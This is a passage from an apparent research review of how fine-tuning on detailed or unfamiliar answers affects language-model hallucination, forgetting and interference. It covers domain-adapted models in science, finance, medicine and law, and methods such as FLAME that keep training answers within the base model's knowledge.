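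The hypothesis implies that a model fine-tuned on elaborate answers it couldn't have written itself will imitate their level of detail. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Edith Wilson. A model fine-tuned on detailed biographies generates the false claims that she was first lady from 1958 to 1962 and the wife of Lyndon Johnson. She was married to Woodrow Wilson, who left office in 1921. A model fine-tuned on one-line biographies generates only the statement that she was a former first lady, which is true but not very informative.

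But this is an illustration, and their measurements of long answers don't test the point. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies and plot summaries, and found that its answers contained fewer true facts and more false ones as subjects became less familiar. But they defined an unfamiliar subject as one on which the base model made many errors, so a rise in errors was likely whatever the training answers contained. They also acknowledge that their hypothesis covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. A biography of a minor politician, for example, would probably mix facts the model has learned well with facts it has learned only partly.

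### Training on weakly stored facts

A model may store a fact only weakly even if the fact appeared in its pre-training data. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that training on such facts also harms factual accuracy. In their account, a model asked for someone's occupation can either use what it has stored about the person or take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor. They argue that training on obscure people strengthens the shortcut.

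The main experiment kept the training answers the same and changed only the subjects. The researchers used questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answer was the most common one in its category (USA, soccer or actor). They split these questions by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. The popular half included the actor Vanessa Angel, and the obscure half included the actor Edwin Wallock. All the test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to answer "actor" would fail.

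A Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered 20.1% of the test questions correctly without fine-tuning, 37.4% after training on obscure subjects, and 44.5% after training on popular ones. The blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned models, because both training sets had the same answers in the same proportions. The models must have differed in how well they used the name in the question.

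Ghosal and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They analyze a very simple transformer, with one layer, in which the strength of a stored fact is

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where s is the subject, r the relation (such as occupation), a the answer, φ turns a token into a vector, and W_V is the matrix that holds the associations. S is large if the subject alone points strongly to the right answer. A training step compares how much the subject and the question words each help to predict the answer. If the subject helps more, the step shifts attention toward it. If the fact is weak, the question words help more and attention shifts toward them. The question words are the same for everyone, so a step on Edwin Wallock reduces attention to the subject in every question about an occupation.

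In this model, W_V can stay unchanged while the answers go wrong, which means the knowledge is still there but the model no longer uses it. After a small loss of attention, the model still recalls a fact if S is large but not if S is small. The Llama results fit this. The model trained on obscure subjects paid less attention to the subject's name. It did about as well as the other model on the most popular fifth of the test questions but worse on less popular ones, so training on famous people was better preparation for questions about obscure people.

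In these results, overreach and forgetting are hard to separate. The model learns to guess, as in Schulman's account, but it also loses answers it could otherwise have given. The damage is fairly easy to reduce by mixing in popular facts. When Ghosal and colleagues trained on a random half of larger question sets, which included both popular and obscure facts, the model did much better than with the obscure half and only slightly worse than with the popular half.

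### Learning new facts slowly and losing old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that later work on forgetting builds on. They started by measuring what the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They prompted it with each question in ten different ways, each time including four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which chance plays a part. That makes 170 answers per question. Their system, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts questions into four categories by the results:

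| Category | Definition | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
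| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from simple facts in Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues made training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested the models on questions about other subjects. Learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County couldn't help with any test question, so the test measured how well a model used what it knew before fine-tuning.

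The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known training facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as training continued and the model memorized the Unknown facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, also found that models learn facts slowly during fine-tuning.

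Training on one category at a time shows how large the damage can be. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best stopping point, then after 50 epochs:

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

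After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with all ten prompts. The top two rows also complicate Ghosal and colleagues' advice to train on the best-known facts, because training on MaybeKnown facts produced the better model. Its advantage came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions.

Stopping training when performance peaked avoided nearly all of the harm. Deleting the Unknown facts from a mixed training set made almost no difference at that point, but it helped a lot after 50 epochs, because models trained only on the remaining known facts had barely declined. Gekhman and colleagues warn that stopping early may work less well in ordinary instruction tuning, where performance on different tasks may peak at different times.

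They also fitted a straight line to results from all the training sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The line explains 86% of the variation, but its predictions are only approximate at the extremes. For a model that has memorized its training set, it predicts 36.4% when half the facts are Unknown (the real figure was 38.8%) and 28.6% when all of them are (the real figure was 25.8%). Since the half-Unknown model had peaked at 43.0%, the first half of the Unknown facts seems to have done less damage than the second half.

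By contrast, in Becker and colleagues' experiment with biographies, a half-unknown training set did about as much harm as an all-unknown one, possibly because the two experiments measured different failures. Forgetting may keep growing as the model memorizes more new facts, while a modest number of examples may be enough to teach it to answer every question.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned a general behavior of answering without a basis in their knowledge. They tested the models on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, and Unknown training facts lowered accuracy on those questions too. For example, training on where places are could lead to errors about who founded a company. But they say they didn't distinguish between a model that has lost a fact and one that still has it and fails to produce it.

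Replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" also leaves the cause unclear, because it removes the new facts and the encouragement to guess at the same time. In a half-Unknown training set, this change raised accuracy on the questions the model answered to 61.8%, and that figure didn't fall with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at its best point, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, against 43% for the ordinary model.

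### New names that resemble old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the answers are lost mainly because similar facts interfere with each other. They first repeated the earlier experiment with newer open models, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and testing on other HighlyKnown facts. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reached 93% on the test facts within one or two epochs and then fell to 78%. Without the Unknown facts, it ended at 96%. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower with the Unknown facts than without them.

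Accuracy fell more on facts the model had recalled less reliably. On MaybeKnown questions, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Kaplan and colleagues also found that freezing parts of the network so that it couldn't learn the new facts largely prevented the losses, so fine-tuning alone did not cause them.

They then set out three possible causes and what each predicts:

- **Behavior.** The model learns to answer whether or not it knows, so any unknown facts should do similar damage.
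- **Capacity.** New facts take up room in the network, so damage should depend on how many there are.
- **Interference.** Learning a fact disturbs the stored facts closest to it, so damage should depend on resemblance.

To tell these apart, the researchers taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some of the places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording, countries and training procedure were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in either case.

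Training on a million new facts about name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places it had known by 39 points. When the facts used random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Kaplan and colleagues found almost no difference when they replaced the countries in these facts with invented countries or random labels. Accuracy still fell by about 40 points with the name-like places and about 4 with the identifiers.

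This is hard to explain by a capacity limit, since a million random strings should take up at least as much capacity as a million pronounceable names. It also rules out the behavioral explanation that every unknown fact makes the model more likely to guess on every question.

A further test varied the resemblance by degrees. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss rose steadily with similarity:

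| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model's internal representations of real places changed as well. They drifted by about 5% early in training with either kind of name, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to the model learning the question format. The drift stopped there with random identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like places.

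### The memory formula and where it fails

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory, which retrieves an answer when given something close to the right key. The score of a possible answer y for a subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

- k_x is the key, the model's internal representation of the subject (Milan).
- u_y is the direction in the model's output that stands for the answer (Italy).
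- W is the memory, a matrix formed by adding together one product u kᵀ for each stored fact.

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Now suppose it takes one training step on a new fact j, that Bergadena is in Greece. The score of answer y for an old subject h changes by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ρ_jh

Here η is the learning rate, a is the new answer (Greece), and ū is the average of the output directions, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each answer. The angle brackets are a dot product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. The last factor, ρ_jh, is the overlap between the new key and the old one. Learning about Bergadena therefore also pushes Milan's answer toward Greece, in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two names are.

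Adding up many such pushes gives an estimate of the chance that the model forgets the old fact:

chance of forgetting h ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

- m_h is the margin, the lead of the right answer over the runner-up before fine-tuning.
- d is the number of dimensions in a key.
- S_h is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and all the new keys. It equals M, the number of new facts, times the average squared overlap.
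- g is a decreasing function, so forgetting rises when S_h rises or the margin shrinks.

The formula correctly orders the four kinds of name at 10,000 facts. It also explains why MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller margins, are more fragile. A stricter check is to enter the reported similarities into the formula and compare its predictions with the results at both scales. The predictions below assume that g is the tail of a normal distribution and that every fact has the same margin. They use one free parameter, fitted to the result for name-like places at 10,000 facts.

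| Invented names | New facts (M) | S_h | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 10,000 | 2,025 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 10,000 | 3,364 | 6 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 10,000 | 4,096 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 10,000 | 5,041 | (fitted) | 10.3 |
| Random identifiers | 1,000,000 | 202,500 | 42 | about 4 |
| Name-like | 1,000,000 | 504,100 | 45 | 39 |

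Five of the six rows look reasonable for such a crude model, but the row for a million random identifiers is far off. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only the order of the results, so the exact percentages aren't a fair test, but the order is wrong too. S_h is 40 times as large for a million identifiers as for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should cause more forgetting, but they cause less than half as much.

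This problem doesn't come from using average similarities. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so S_h is at least 202,500 for the million identifiers. For the 10,000 name-like places it is at most 10,000, because overlap can't exceed 1. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the identifiers' mild effect to S_h growing slowly with M when overlap is low. But S_h is proportional to M at any fixed overlap, so a hundred times as many facts makes it a hundred times as large.

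The formula could still hold if the overlap that affects recall is much smaller than the measured similarity, since representations of unrelated strings may share many features unrelated to geography. The effective overlap of a million identifiers would have to be about 0.07 instead of 0.45 for them to do no more damage than 10,000 name-like places. Alternatively, the network may learn to treat everything beginning with "Loc_" as a separate class. The derivation rules this out by assuming that the keys stay fixed during training, but the measured drift shows that at least the keys of real places move.

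The experiments therefore support the interference explanation better than they support this formula. Resemblance clearly matters, but a developer couldn't use S_h to predict how much a model will forget from a larger dataset.

### Which failure do long answers show?

Kaplan and colleagues present their results as evidence against a behavioral cause, but they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes false answers about subjects the model never knew. Their findings are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, who claim that models fall back on a blind guess when a question is unfamiliar and found that answers to familiar questions were mostly correct.

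Even forgetting could have a narrower, behavioral explanation. A model might learn to guess a country whenever it sees something that looks like a place name, and then do the same with real places. Random identifiers don't look like place names, so training on them wouldn't spread the habit. This explanation also predicts that more name-like strings do more damage. The drift in the internal representations favors interference as the explanation, but habit could still contribute.

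These results are also harder to apply to elaborate data because the main tests of forgetting required the model to give a short answer to every question. A model writing a biography can become less truthful just by including more claims, even if it has forgotten nothing.

Overreach may be a larger problem than forgetting in ordinary instruction tuning, because training may stop before the model forgets much. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tracked its accuracy on 229 facts it had known well. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% over the first three epochs and fell to about 80% by the fifth, a net loss equivalent to about six questions. Wu and colleagues trained for three epochs in the experiments where removing unfamiliar claims raised truthfulness. If their models followed a similar course, they had forgotten little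 when training stopped. The comparison is quite uncertain, because their base models were larger and their training answers had different contents.

When Becker and colleagues tested UNIT-cut, which removes unfamiliar claims from the training answers, the model made fewer unsupported claims in its biographies but about as many supported ones. This also suggests that the model had stopped guessing. If the unfamiliar claims had made it forget facts, removing them should have restored some of those facts and increased the number of supported claims. The evidence isn't conclusive, because UNIT-cut also shortens the training answers. The model may have recovered some facts without stating more of them because it had learned to write less.

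## What happens in models adapted to science, finance and medicine?

In studies published in 2026, models adapted to a specialist field were often less accurate than general models, though some were more accurate. Few of these studies can show whether elaborate training answers caused the difference. Wu and colleagues, who used LFRQA as a stand-in for domain data, could compare two versions of the same training answers, but developers of real specialist models usually change several things at once. They may continue pre-training on millions of papers, add practice at calculation, or start from a chat model that another company has already fine-tuned. Most comparisons are therefore between a specialist model and a general chat model rather than a base model.

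### Scientific paragraphs and their citations

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt names a concept, usually the subject of a highly cited survey paper, and asks for a 200-word paragraph. A second prompt asks for references that support the paragraph. The researchers tested 18 models, including seven open scientific models paired with general counterparts.

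They measured three kinds of error:

- **Unsupported claims.** The main score is a support rate checked against the survey paper, with a penalty for paragraphs that contain few claims. For eight models they also computed VeriScore, which uses Google results and here takes the form of F1@19.
- **Overclaiming.** No tool detects this directly. As substitutes, they scored how certain the wording sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6, and recorded the probability the model gave to its own words.
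- **Invented citations.** The citation score is an F1 with a target of five real references. A reference counts as real if its title closely matches one in CrossRef, a register of academic publications.

Pooled results favor the general models. The median support score was 0.667 for general models and 0.632 for specialists, the median VeriScore was 0.647 against 0.600, and the median citation score was 0.182 against zero. With thousands of answers in each group, all these differences are statistically significant, but they are small, between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations.

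The results for the pairs are less uniform. Each cell shows the general model's average, then the specialist's. The last column converts the average log probability into a typical probability per token.

| Specialist (general model) | Support score | Citation score | Certainty of wording | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.79 → 4.79 | 70% → 69% |
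| SciLitLLM 7B (Qwen2.5) | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM 14B (Qwen2.5) | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.81 → 4.79 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3) | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.85 → 4.91 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3) | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.83 → 4.85 | 86% → 90% |
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2) | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.77 → 4.82 | 85% → 80% |
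| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2) | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.79 → 4.80 | 81% → 84% |

Citation scores fell in all seven pairs, while support scores fell in five and stayed level in the two SciTulu pairs. VeriScore, available for three pairs, fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for SciLitLLM 7B, barely changed for SciTulu 70B, and rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute OpenScholar's gain to retrieval, which it was built to use, but they also say the models in their test answered without documents.

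The specialists may have scored lower on citations because they gave fewer references, not because they invented more. Every specialist gave fewer than its counterpart, which makes it harder to reach the target of five real ones. S1-Base 8B, for example, gave 5.9 on average, compared with 12.5 for Qwen3 8B. The two smallest Tulu models tended to copy the example references from the prompt, so their scores are weak evidence. The fairest comparison is between SciLitLLM 14B and Qwen2.5, which gave almost the same number of references (5.5 and 5.7). SciLitLLM still scored lower, though by less than most specialists did.

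The support scores have a more serious weakness, which is that the automatic support labels matched human judgments on only 61% of a sample of claims. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. This agreement is barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). VeriScore agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27, but they had relied mainly on its search results. The annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of claims.

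Random mistakes by the checker would tend to hide a real difference between models rather than create one, so the five falls may well be real. But a survey paper doesn't contain every true statement about its subject, so a specialist that supplied true but less common facts could lose points. Perplexity's Sonar, which can search the web, had the lowest support score of all 18 models, perhaps for this reason.

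### Do specialists sound surer than they are?

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that scientific models use more confident wording than general models but are less certain internally. In the pooled data, the scientific models' wording scored 4.869 for certainty against 4.837 for the general models, and their typical token probability was about 86% against 88%. They suggest that scientific papers use assertive language, and the models have learned the style without the knowledge behind it.

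Of the seven pairs, only those with S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B clearly show both changes. SciLitLLM 7B sounded less certain than its counterpart, and the two largest specialists gave their own words higher rather than lower probabilities. The pooled general group also includes two Llama 2 chat models from which no specialist was directly trained. Both gave unusually high probabilities to their own words, which widened the gap.

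A low token probability can also reflect uncertainty about wording. Claim-conditioned probability filters this out, but this measure doesn't. The finding reasonably describes two small models, but the evidence doesn't support a general effect of scientific training.

### Longer answers, or worse ones?

If elaborate training answers caused the losses, we would expect the specialists to write more claims and get more of them wrong. Multiplying the support score by the average number of claims gives a rough test:

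| Specialist | Claims per paragraph | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1-Base 8B | 22.2 → 24.6 | 14.9 → 14.9 | 7.3 → 9.7 |
| S1-Base 32B | 24.7 → 29.6 | 16.3 → 18.0 | 8.4 → 11.6 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 17.1 → 14.4 | 11.1 → 8.6 | 6.0 → 5.8 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 18.5 → 15.4 | 12.3 → 9.3 | 6.2 → 6.1 |

S1-Base 32B fits the trade-off between detail and accuracy, making about two more supported claims per paragraph and three more unsupported ones. S1-Base 8B added only unsupported claims. SciLitLLM wrote shorter paragraphs than its counterparts, with fewer supported claims but no fewer unsupported ones. Its shorter paragraphs may explain some of its apparent loss of accuracy, since the support score penalizes paragraphs with few claims and VeriScore rewards coverage.

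The training data makes elaborate answers seem even less likely to be the main cause. SciLitLLM's developers continued pre-training on textbooks and journal papers (12.7 billion tokens) as well as general text, then fine-tuned on about three million examples, most of them general instructions. S1-Base's developers continued pre-training on 170 million scientific papers, then fine-tuned on scientific reasoning. Support scores fell most in these two families, and little or not at all in SciTulu and OpenScholar, whose disclosed training consists only of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only four families and they differ in many other ways. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for training method, choice of texts or the mix of data.

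A small study of software documentation shows another problem with attributing long answers to specialist data. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 chat model, on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. On test questions, the model's answers averaged 86 words, while the reference answers averaged 48. GPT-4 graded 44% of the model's answers as correct, 38% as correct with extra detail, and 18% as wrong.

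The researchers didn't check whether the extra detail was true, so the second group could contain many false claims. They also didn't test Llama 2 before fine-tuning. If the training answers were about as short as the reference answers, the model can't have learned the length of its own answers from them. It may have kept the habits of its earlier chat training.

The same study does show how a model can write fluently about a domain it has barely learned. Porwal and colleagues asked their model to describe 39 Lamini functions and parameters. It succeeded with 20 of the 23 whose names reveal their purpose, such as "cancel_job", but with only 3 of the other 16. They then described a task and asked which function performs it, and the model named the right one for 9 of the 23 it had described correctly across both groups. When they mixed each of those nine names with similar invented ones, the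 model picked the right name only once. Most of its apparent knowledge seems to have come from the names.

### Invented figures in financial summaries

Fine-tuning clearly caused a problem in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), a study of financial summaries. Li and Liu started with Mistral 7B, an open chat model, and trained small add-on matrices while leaving its original weights unchanged. One version was trained on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial language tasks, such as summarizing a report or listing its risks. Another was also trained on 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

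The test consisted of 240 texts to summarize, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. A hallucination here is a quantitative claim that the supplied text doesn't support, so the study measures faithfulness to a document rather than recall of facts.

Li and Liu sort these claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. A program can find the first by searching for currency symbols next to numbers. The second requires comparing each number with the source, and the third requires understanding what a sentence implies. The last three columns give the percentage of summaries that the automatic checks flagged:

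| Level | Example of an invented claim | Original model | Language training | Language, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| 2: explicit but covert | "3.3 billion" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| 3: implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

The original model's error figures are too high, because almost all the amounts flagged were real and copied from annual reports, and at level 3 the checker often flagged faithful paraphrases. The level 2 figures for the fine-tuned models are probably too low, because the checker missed nearly half of the cases that both human annotators identified. The level 1 figures are the most reliable, since the checker missed only about 1% of confirmed cases.

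One source text reports that a company's data center revenue rose 142%, and the original model repeated that figure. The model with language training instead gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which is in the text. Li and Liu call this template injection, because the same phrases and amounts recur whatever the source. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this model's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%.

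Unfamiliar facts can't easily explain these errors, since the prompt contained everything the model needed. The model seems to have learned that a financial summary contains certain figures, and to supply typical ones when the source has none. This resembles the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe, except that here the model also often ignored figures that were in the source. Training on the examples raised an automatic grade for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, but lowered the grade for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6.

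Li and Liu also argue that learning to calculate makes invention worse. Their breakdown of overt inventions supports this for only one kind of source:

| Source text | Language training | Language, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 100% | 100% |
| Annual report, no amounts | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 58.8% | 95% |
| Annual report, with amounts | 90% | 85% |

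On real annual reports, the model with the additional training invented overt amounts less often. The whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts.

To check whether the amount of training mattered, the researchers trained another model on 3,500 language examples, as many as the model with calculation exercises had in total. Its rate of overt invention was 64.6%, but on the synthetic texts the researchers inspected, the model repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented figures. So this control can't isolate the effect of calculation exercises, and nobody tested the concept questions separately.

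The comparison with the original model is much stronger. That model almost never invented amounts, but fine-tuning it on a thousand uniform examples made it do so in most summaries. More varied examples, including some summaries without figures, might have prevented this, but that is untested. The result also comes from only one 7-billion-parameter model, so it shows that narrow training data can cause invented amounts, but not that financial fine-tuning usually does.

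### Medical terms and medical models

Medical evidence is more mixed. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models chose the definition of a term in a health record from five options. The general model answered 76.1% correctly and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other test, the models judged whether a layperson would fail to understand a term. The general model scored higher, at 58.8% to UltraMedical's 53.1%.

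UltraMedical was also overconfident on both tests. On the second test, it was wrong and the general model right in 368 cases, and in 367 of those it had classified an everyday term, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. The general model tended to make the opposite mistake, such as treating "dressings" on a wound as an ordinary word.

But the labels in this test are questionable. All the terms came from a dataset in which experts had marked words that people with limited schooling might not understand. Keng and Sun then relabelled a term as "not jargon" if a program found its medical definition similar to an everyday one. When UltraMedical labelled such a term difficult, its answer matched the experts' label but not the program's. The 5.7-point gap may therefore reflect a different definition of jargon as much as a loss of understanding.

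The study's analysis of the models' internal components also suggests a change of emphasis more than a loss of knowledge. The same few components contributed most to choosing the right definition in both models. UltraMedical relied more on some components that favor the answer "jargon", and reducing their influence raised its score on the second test from 53.1% to 56.1%. Both tests required a single-letter answer, so they don't measure whether UltraMedical writes longer or less truthful answers. Keng and Sun note that they can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because UltraMedical's training data and procedure might both matter. They tried to train a controlled version but couldn't get a reliable model.

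Other comparisons use models that are even less alike. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 45% to 57% for three medical models and 21% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the medical models were adapted from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the original Llama, and the last two are much older than Llama 3.1. The difference in starting models could account for the entire gap.

Studies of models that interpret medical images also compare models that differ in more than their medical training. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), general models beat medical models of the same size on every type of image, but one of the two comparisons was between Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's MedGemma. A review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), reports a median hallucination-free rate of 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones.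 It found no significant difference between the groups in general performance, which suggests that ordinary accuracy tests can miss a tendency to hallucinate. The medians come from different collections of models, so they can't show that medical training caused the gap.

General and specialist models may differ in the kind of errors they make as well as the rate. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), general models usually kept to the patient's case but added invented details. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a sleep disturbance, and a remedy for it, to the case of a patient with a cough. Specialist models more often reused material from other cases or substituted a different disease. The reused material resembles the recurring figures in Li and Liu's financial summaries, although the general and specialist models in this study were not matched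 pairs either.

### When domain training improved accuracy

MedGemma looks better when compared with the general model from the same family. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared it with Google's Gemma 3 at two sizes. The medical version's hallucination score was lower by 0.064 with 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.020 with 27 billion. Its recall of relevant facts changed by only about 0.01 in either direction, so the medical models hallucinated less without losing correct detail.

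This is stronger evidence about medical training than MedGemma's loss to Qwen3-VL, because a comparison across model families also reflects everything else their developers did differently. MedGemma's win over another Qwen model is weak evidence for the same reason. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found a hallucination rate of 65.1% for MedGemma 27B and 77.4% for Qwen3 32B. The medically fine-tuned models averaged 64%, against 67% for general ones, but the test used only 131 prompts, so that difference could easily be chance. The prompts had all made older GPT models hallucinate, so the rates are far higher than in normal use.

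In law, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, used SFT on example answers, then trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. The model cited a larger share of statutes without hallucination, and its legal claims became more truthful. Legal fine-tuning can therefore increase accuracy when developers design it for that purpose, but this result doesn't show that SFT alone would have helped.

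El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, found a larger benefit from further pre-training. They asked models factual questions about case law and legislation and allowed them to abstain. Additional pre-training on legal documents, in the model SaulLM, raised factual precision from 63% to 81%. Some of that gain could come from declining difficult questions, though the pre-training may also have taught the model new facts.

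Further pre-training doesn't guarantee accuracy, since SciLitLLM and S1-Base both had it and scored below their general counterparts. The form of the test may explain part of the contrast. The legal questions had specific answers and models could decline to answer, while in SciFactCheck they had to write 200 words on every concept. A model that has learned more facts could do better on questions like the legal ones and still make unsupported claims when it has to write a whole paragraph.

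## Can training answers be limited to what the model already knows?

Developers can keep many of the facts a base model doesn't know out of its training answers. This usually makes the fine-tuned model more accurate, but often makes its answers less detailed. Much of the lead held by the method with the best published scores comes from declining to answer.

Methods for doing this aim to keep the length, structure and tone that a training answer teaches and drop the facts the base model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT, meaning that every claim in a training answer should be one the base model knows. Claims already in the prompt are exempt because the model doesn't need to recall them. The requirement also covers knowledge that an answer depends on but doesn't state, such as the fact that a haiku has three lines.

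Nobody can list what a model knows, so each method needs some way of estimating it.

### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest approach is to let the base model write its own training answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, arrived at it through a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. They had the base model write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents to draw on. They then fine-tuned one model on each set and tested both on 183 people:

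| Source of the test biographies | Support rate | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The base model was 16 points more accurate when it wrote biographies with documents than from memory, but training on the more accurate biographies did not produce a more accurate model. That model made about two more false claims per biography than the one trained on biographies written from memory, and no more correct claims. The 2.2-point gap between the two trained models, measured on 183 people, is weak evidence that the more accurate training answers did harm, but fairly good evidence that they didn't help.

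A companion experiment had a much larger effect. Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. When they trained their model to favor biographies written using documents over its own biographies, the support rate fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography.

FLAME tries to limit training answers to what the model already knows when fine-tuning on general instructions. A model first sorts the prompts by whether they need factual answers. Those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For each factual prompt, the base model is given five similar prompts with human answers and generates ten answers of its own, which replace the human one.

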